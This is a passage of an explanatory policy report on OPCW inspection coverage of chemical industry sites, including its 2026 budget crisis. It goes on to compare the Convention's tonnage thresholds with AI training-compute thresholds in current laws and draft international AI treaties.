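
### The average wait for a visit

Dividing the number of inspectable sites by the number of inspections in a year gives a rough average wait for an inspection. For OCPFs, the 2015 figures gave a yearly chance of inspection of about 4 per cent and an average wait of 25 years. The table repeats the calculation with 2025 inspections and site counts from the end of 2024.

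| Category | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2025 | Yearly chance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 21% | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| OCPFs | 4,441 | 130 | 2.9% | 34 years |

The average wait for an OCPF inspection has grown by about nine years since 2015, mostly because there are fewer inspections. A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold is about seven times as likely as an OCPF to be inspected in a given year. This fits the treaty's emphasis on Schedule 2 chemicals, but a precursor plant's chance of inspection rises sharply at 10 tonnes as a result.

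If every OCPF had the same 2.9 per cent chance of inspection each year, about a quarter would have been inspected after ten years. More than a third would still not have been inspected after 34 years, the average wait.

In practice, the selection formula and the cap make sites' chances of inspection very unequal. In a country with 1,000 declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the cap alone means an average wait of at least 50 years. An operator there who considered cheating would have less reason to fear an inspection than the worldwide average suggests, unless the formula gave the site a high score.

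If the Secretariat carried out 241 inspections in 2027, 169 of them at OCPFs, as in the 2015 budget, the average wait would fall to about 26 years, almost as short as in 2015.

### The 2026 plan and the budget crisis

By 10 March 2026, the Secretariat had completed 45 of the year's 210 planned inspections (21 per cent), which put it on schedule. But the Director-General warned governments that month that the full plan might not be feasible, citing worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions on operations in several countries. He also urged governments to pay their contributions on time, since late payments had forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve fund in 2025.

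By November money had become the main problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) quotes her as saying she had ordered every branch of the Secretariat to stop operations from 1 December, so that it could also review its plans for 2027.

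The OPCW had apparently not published an inspection total for 2026 by early December. If it had spread the 210 inspections evenly over the year, a month's pause would eliminate 17 or 18 and leave about 192, slightly fewer than in 2025. The actual shortfall could be smaller if inspectors had finished most of their visits by then, or larger if the problems in March had already delayed them.

The more serious threat is to the 241 inspections planned for 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, delivered in November 2025, welcomed the return to that number and called for adequate resources for verification "on an ongoing basis". Governments had agreed on the higher number in the budget, but the Secretariat cannot carry out that many inspections with a quarter of its income missing.

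### Late declarations

Governments had until 31 March 2026 to report on their activities in 2025. Seventy-two did so on time, including six that reported having nothing to declare. The year before, 76 had met the deadline.

Another 21 governments with something to declare for 2024 sent their declarations late. Most delays were short, and seven governments, including Belgium and Singapore, were no more than eight days late. Six were more than three months late: Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Kuwait, Myanmar, Serbia and Turkmenistan. Kuwait's declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, a day before its declaration for 2025 was due.

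Few of these delays can have affected which sites were chosen for inspection in 2026. If the Secretariat froze its data in early November, as it did for the 2022 inspections, Kuwait's was the only late declaration for 2024 that contained an OCPF update and arrived too late to be used in the selection.

In 2024, about 96 per cent of the countries with declarable OCPFs updated their lists at least partly. The updates covered 99.5 per cent of the known sites, leaving roughly 23 without current information. The countries that did not update their lists evidently had few sites.

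By the end of March 2026, 101 of the 193 States Parties had sent a declaration for 2024, and 11 of these reported no relevant activities. The other 92 States Parties had sent none. Many of them probably have no large chemical plants, but the lack of a declaration does not show whether officials have looked for any.

### Errors and missing plants

Inspectors often find gaps in the declarations that governments do send. In 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024, the OPCW recommended that the government provide further information in its declaration. Most of these gaps were presumably minor, because only 11 inspections raised issues that required further attention.

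In the same year, inspectors visited three OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations. These made up about 2 per cent of OCPF visits, compared with 6 per cent of the sites selected between 2000 and 2006. If 2 per cent of all OCPFs listed as inspectable were listed by mistake, there would be about 100 such sites. This estimate is crude because it rests on three cases and the Secretariat does not choose sites with equal probability.

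Inspectors visit declared sites, so they can discover that one should not have been declared, but they have no routine way to find sites that should have been declared and were not. A falling error rate among declared sites is therefore weak evidence that governments are finding more of the plants they should declare, although a government that keeps careful records probably makes fewer errors of both kinds.

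Governments discovered some Schedule 2 sites years late, and national authorities have doubts about their OCPF lists, which suggests that plants are missing from the declarations. Officials may find an unknown maker or user of a scheduled chemical through mismatches in trade figures, but not a missing OCPF. Judging by published reports, the OPCW does not release a count of undeclared plants that were discovered later, or of those that the Secretariat found itself.

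The size of the gap also depends on which plants count as relevant. In 2024 governments held informal talks on two borderline groups, biological production processes and highly active drug ingredients. A wider rule would lower the measured coverage at first, because plants now outside the rules would count as undeclared.

### Britain as an example

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes yearly counts of British declarations and inspections going back to 1997. The UK National Authority, part of the department, contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect the data. In 2025, 66 of them declared large-scale production of unscheduled organic chemicals, nine declared Schedule 2 activities and one declared a Schedule 1 facility.

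The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025. Three were at sites making unscheduled organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one. The other two were at the defence laboratory at Porton Down, which has the country's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and a facility for destroying old chemical weapons. None of the five inspections left any issues unresolved.

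The record is long enough to show how the chance of inspection has changed for British makers of unscheduled organic chemicals. The table counts organisations, some of which may have more than one site, so the waits for inspection are approximate.

| Period | Average number of declaring organisations | Inspections in the period | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2007 | 133 | 15 | 44 years |
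| 2008 to 2012 | 105 | 24 | 22 years |
| 2013 to 2017 | 90 | 26 | 17 years |
| 2018 to 2022 | 78 | 15 | 26 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | 69 | 13 | 16 years |

The waits became shorter after 2007, when the OPCW stopped giving every country the same chance of inspection and the number of British producers fell. Visits have generally become more frequent, except in the pandemic years, and the latest wait is less than half the worldwide average for 2025.

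The cap on inspections will probably prevent much further improvement. A country with 70 declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs can receive at most six or seven inspections of them a year. Britain received six in 2024, when 70 organisations declared such production. If more of these companies close, the limit will fall too.

The British government also knows of work with Schedule 1 chemicals that the OPCW does not inspect. In 2025, eleven organisations had licences to use these chemicals for medicine or research, and two of them could also produce them, but Britain declared only one Schedule 1 facility. The two producers probably make less than 100 grams a year, the amount at which a laboratory has to be declared. A country with a weaker national authority may have no record of such work.

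The British government meets its deadlines and knows its industry well, so its figures are a poor guide to countries where officials have less money or less legal power to question companies.

### Is the coverage good enough?

Supporters of the system can point out that the inspection thresholds exempt few declared sites, and that every country with declared industry has at least one inspectable site. Britain called industry verification a "cornerstone" of the Convention in its 2025 statement. The Director-General told governments in March 2026 that the organisation had a strong record of delivering on its mandates. The inspection totals for 2023 to 2025 support this claim because they measure whether the Secretariat carried out its plan, but they don't show whether that plan was large enough to uncover cheating.

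The case for the present coverage is strongest if its purpose is to build confidence, because that requires a broad sample of plants. Visits to 39 countries in one year provide a fairly broad sample.

The coverage looks much weaker as a means of detecting a short, secret production run. If a government misused one OCPF for two years, and the site had the average chance of inspection, the chance of a visit in that time would be about 6 per cent, and inspectors might still find nothing. If the government misused five such sites for ten years, the chance of at least one visit would be about 77 per cent. Inspectors are therefore more likely to visit a large, long programme in declared plants than a small or brief one.

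Even if the OPCW doubled its OCPF inspections to 260 a year, the chance of a visit in the two-year example would rise only from 6 to 11 per cent. The extra visits would take almost 1,100 inspector-days, about half the number the OPCW used for all industry inspections in 2024.

None of these calculations applies to a plant missing from the list, which has no chance of a routine visit whatever the budget. Countries that survey their companies regularly may have few missing plants, but even for these countries, no one can confirm that from the OPCW's figures.

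Governments could estimate how many declarable plants go undeclared by comparing their declarations with an independent register, such as a list of factories with environmental permits. If officials checked a random sample of 100 plants that met the treaty's thresholds and found 90 of them in the declarations, they could estimate that about 90 per cent of such plants were declared. No worldwide estimate of this kind appears to have been published. Producing one would probably take less inspector time than a large increase in routine visits, because national officials could do most of the work from records they already hold.

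## The chemical thresholds as a precedent for AI computing limits, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers who want international rules for powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have studied arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lawmakers have meanwhile written numerical thresholds for AI that work much like the Convention's tonnage thresholds. Most of these AI thresholds are based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

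### Training compute in current law

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. Lawmakers can therefore use compute to decide which potentially dangerous models need reporting and evaluation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains.

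The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Act classes such models as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

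California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers of these models must publish how they manage the risks if their yearly revenue is above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The act requires safety plans and incident reports. Its final version dropped a third-party audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The American laws are therefore closer to the Convention's declarations, while the EU's powers are closer to the Convention's inspections.

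### Who has borrowed from the Convention

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts the Convention as one of only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since 1945 with verification requirements, but concentrates on nuclear treaties because their record is longer. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) included the OPCW among five case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They credit the OPCW's inspection powers with making the chemical weapons ban more effective than the biological weapons ban, which has no inspectorate. They also suggest copying the OPCW's help with peaceful chemistry, which gives governments a reason to join.

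Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW as an institution, especially on how the OPCW involves industry. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with site visits as a second layer. The OPCW could not do this job under its present mandate because, as Tech Policy Press points out, it cannot compel an AI company to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

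The most detailed borrowing from the Convention is in a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. It cites the Convention as a precedent for declaring facilities, passing national laws to bind private companies, restricting transfers and holding challenge inspections. Its procedure for settling disputes also follows the Convention's, but gives a government five days instead of ten to answer a request for clarification. Governments would update their registers of AI chips every 90 days, whereas chemical declarations are yearly.

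### The numbers in the draft treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds numerical limits in four, whose lead authors are Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre. The table gives their limits on computing speed as approximate numbers of H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second.

| Proposal | Training run needs oversight above | Training run banned above | Chips need oversight above | Chips banned above |
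|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Scher | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | No figure |
| Miotti | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000. In Geneva in 1987, the two options for phosgene differed by a factor of ten.

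Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses but give a reason for each. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They wanted a margin because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The 16-chip limit would affect few individuals because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily complete a banned run. The negotiators in Geneva published no comparable calculation for the Schedule 2 thresholds.

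Such reasoning narrows the range but does not determine the exact number. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and the Convention's Schedule 3 inspection threshold was a similar judgement.

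### Reporting, inspection and risk

Under the Convention, governments report many Schedule 2 sites that are too small for routine inspection. The AI rules mostly lack this middle range, where reporting is required but routine inspection is not. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run above 10^22 FLOP needs both a report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise proposes a single compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management.

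A lower threshold that required only reporting would put little burden on developers and would let regulators see which models were approaching the higher threshold. It would be less useful if developers could get from one threshold to the other within a few weeks, because regulators would have little time to react.

The Convention also sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, such as PSF chemicals, and American policy briefly did the same for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Each of the three current laws sets one compute figure for all the general-purpose models it covers. Scher and colleagues would instead let their technical body relax the limits for uses it considers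 safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Counting runs, companies and chips

New York's frontier AI law originally combined a test for one model with a test for the whole company, much as Schedule 3 of the Convention combines 30 tonnes at a plant with 200 tonnes at a plant site. The law defined a large developer as one that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

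Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of risk. A new company with wealthy investors and few customers could train a very large model and still avoid the heaviest duties. The Convention bases a company's duties only on what its plants do, regardless of its income.

Companies could also try to split a training run between buildings. The EU and California avoid this problem, at least in principle, by counting all the compute used for a model, wherever the computers are. A limit on chips is easier to evade this way, so Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same task. This definition is more exact than the Convention's "relatively self-contained area, structure or building", but inspectors would have to examine the network to apply it.

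A limit on training compute applies to an activity, as a tonnage threshold does, while a limit on chips applies to what equipment could do. Under the Convention, civilian plants are assessed by activity alone. Scher and colleagues use both kinds of limit, which makes sense because large clusters can switch quickly from permitted work to training.

Regulators would prefer to regulate a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model below the threshold. The OPCW has no similar power to add a small, versatile chemical plant to its list. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap, finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant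 catastrophic risk" in future, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

### Small contributions

Under the Convention, a company can generally ignore a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor in a mixture if it makes up 30 per cent or less. California's law, by contrast, adds the operations used for later changes to a model to the total, including those used for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further training. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for later changes, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the law.

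An earlier Californian bill, *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. That is 30 per cent of the bill's main threshold of 10^26, the same percentage as in the chemical rule, though apparently by coincidence.

A modest amount of extra training can give an AI model new abilities, whereas diluting a chemical does not change how much of it is in the mixture. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the treaty, a tenth of the limit for new models. They warn that a better method of fine-tuning could undermine even this limit.

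### Random visits and trade secrets

The OPCW selects plants at random because it can visit only about 3 per cent of those in its largest category each year. AI regulators have far fewer models to examine. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The unit could probably look at every model, but only at some of them closely.

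Random selection would be more useful for small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s, which could mean a great many sites. Their proposed treaty would let its technical body order governments to move chips into fewer buildings. The OPCW cannot order companies to merge their factories, so it inspects only a sample of them.

Protecting company secrets is at least as sensitive an issue for AI as it was for chemicals in the Geneva negotiations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the building, but the technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. A company might accept inspection by an international body more readily than disclosure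 to a rival government's intelligence service.

Daley thinks that even limited reports could reveal too much. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and better analysis could later extract more from old records. A government that feared this would release less data, which would make its rival doubt its compliance more and demand more access. He proposes testing in advance what each monitoring method would reveal, and giving the inspected side proof of what inspectors collected and kept. The Convention's production bands are a simple version of the same idea, though they give the OPCW less information.

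### Why large data centres are easier to find

The largest AI data centres are few and conspicuous, unlike chemical plants, which number in the thousands and look much alike from above. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty in finding those with fewer than 100.

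Chips also come from fewer suppliers than chemicals do. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. An inspectorate could count chips as they left a handful of factories, whereas the OPCW has no comparable point at which to count phosphorus oxychloride.

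Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspecting one is possible with existing methods but takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. A chemical inspector can take a sample and look for traces of a banned substance, but a data centre may hold no evidence of last month's training run if its operator has deleted the records. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest using cameras, measuring power and repeating declared calculations to see whether the results match.

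*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special monitoring hardware. It is much less optimistic about verifying rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Staffing would also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

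They also argue that AI is harder to inspect because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the contrast, since most of the Convention's industry rules also cover chemicals and plants with civilian uses.

### Thresholds that age and models that spread

Despite new equipment such as microreactors, a tonne of a precursor is as dangerous as it was in 1993. A FLOP threshold becomes outdated much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the EU threshold.

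The same trend would weaken a limit on chips. To keep the same control over AI abilities, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

The draft would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. This is its largest departure from the Convention, which does not stop chemists from improving ordinary industrial processes. The ban would be hard to enforce because a few researchers with common computers might make an important discovery.

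By contrast, as developers spend more on training, more models pass a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer exceptional. The EU threshold could therefore be both too low to single out the leading models and too high to catch small, efficient ones. Raising it would solve only the first problem.

AI rules have easier formal amendment procedures than the Convention's annexes. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues would let a Director-General change a limit immediately for 30 days. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. In late July the official text still set the threshold at 10^25 operations.

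AI models can be copied, a problem that chemical inspectors never face. The theft of a tonne of precursor may show up in the owner's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original intact. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 FLOP and do not think anyone could stop people from using those that developers have released openly. Inspectors could verify the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but they could not confirm that every copy of a model had been deleted.

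Timing therefore matters more for AI than for chemicals. Discovering a secret chemical plant after a month of production may still prevent most of the harm. Daley writes that a system which detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He also points out that a finished model can gain abilities when given more computing time for each answer, without any new training run for inspectors to find.

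### Powerful states

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical weapons were easier to give up because they had limited military value, while AI promises military and economic advantages. The Convention's record partly supports this, since the United States and Russia agreed to destroy very large arsenals. But the argument applies more to the ban than to the thresholds. Governments could still want a reporting rule for AI if each feared being surprised by the others.

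Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, doubts how far the OPCW and the IAEA can serve as models. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil still values international inspectors as a trusted source of facts, but questions what happens after they report a violation by a major power or its ally.

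The same difficulty affects challenge inspections, which have never taken place under the Convention, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Under Article IX, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. Scher and colleagues would instead require consensus in a council initially made up of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. No government would then have to make an accusation, but inspectors would still need the country concerned to let them in.
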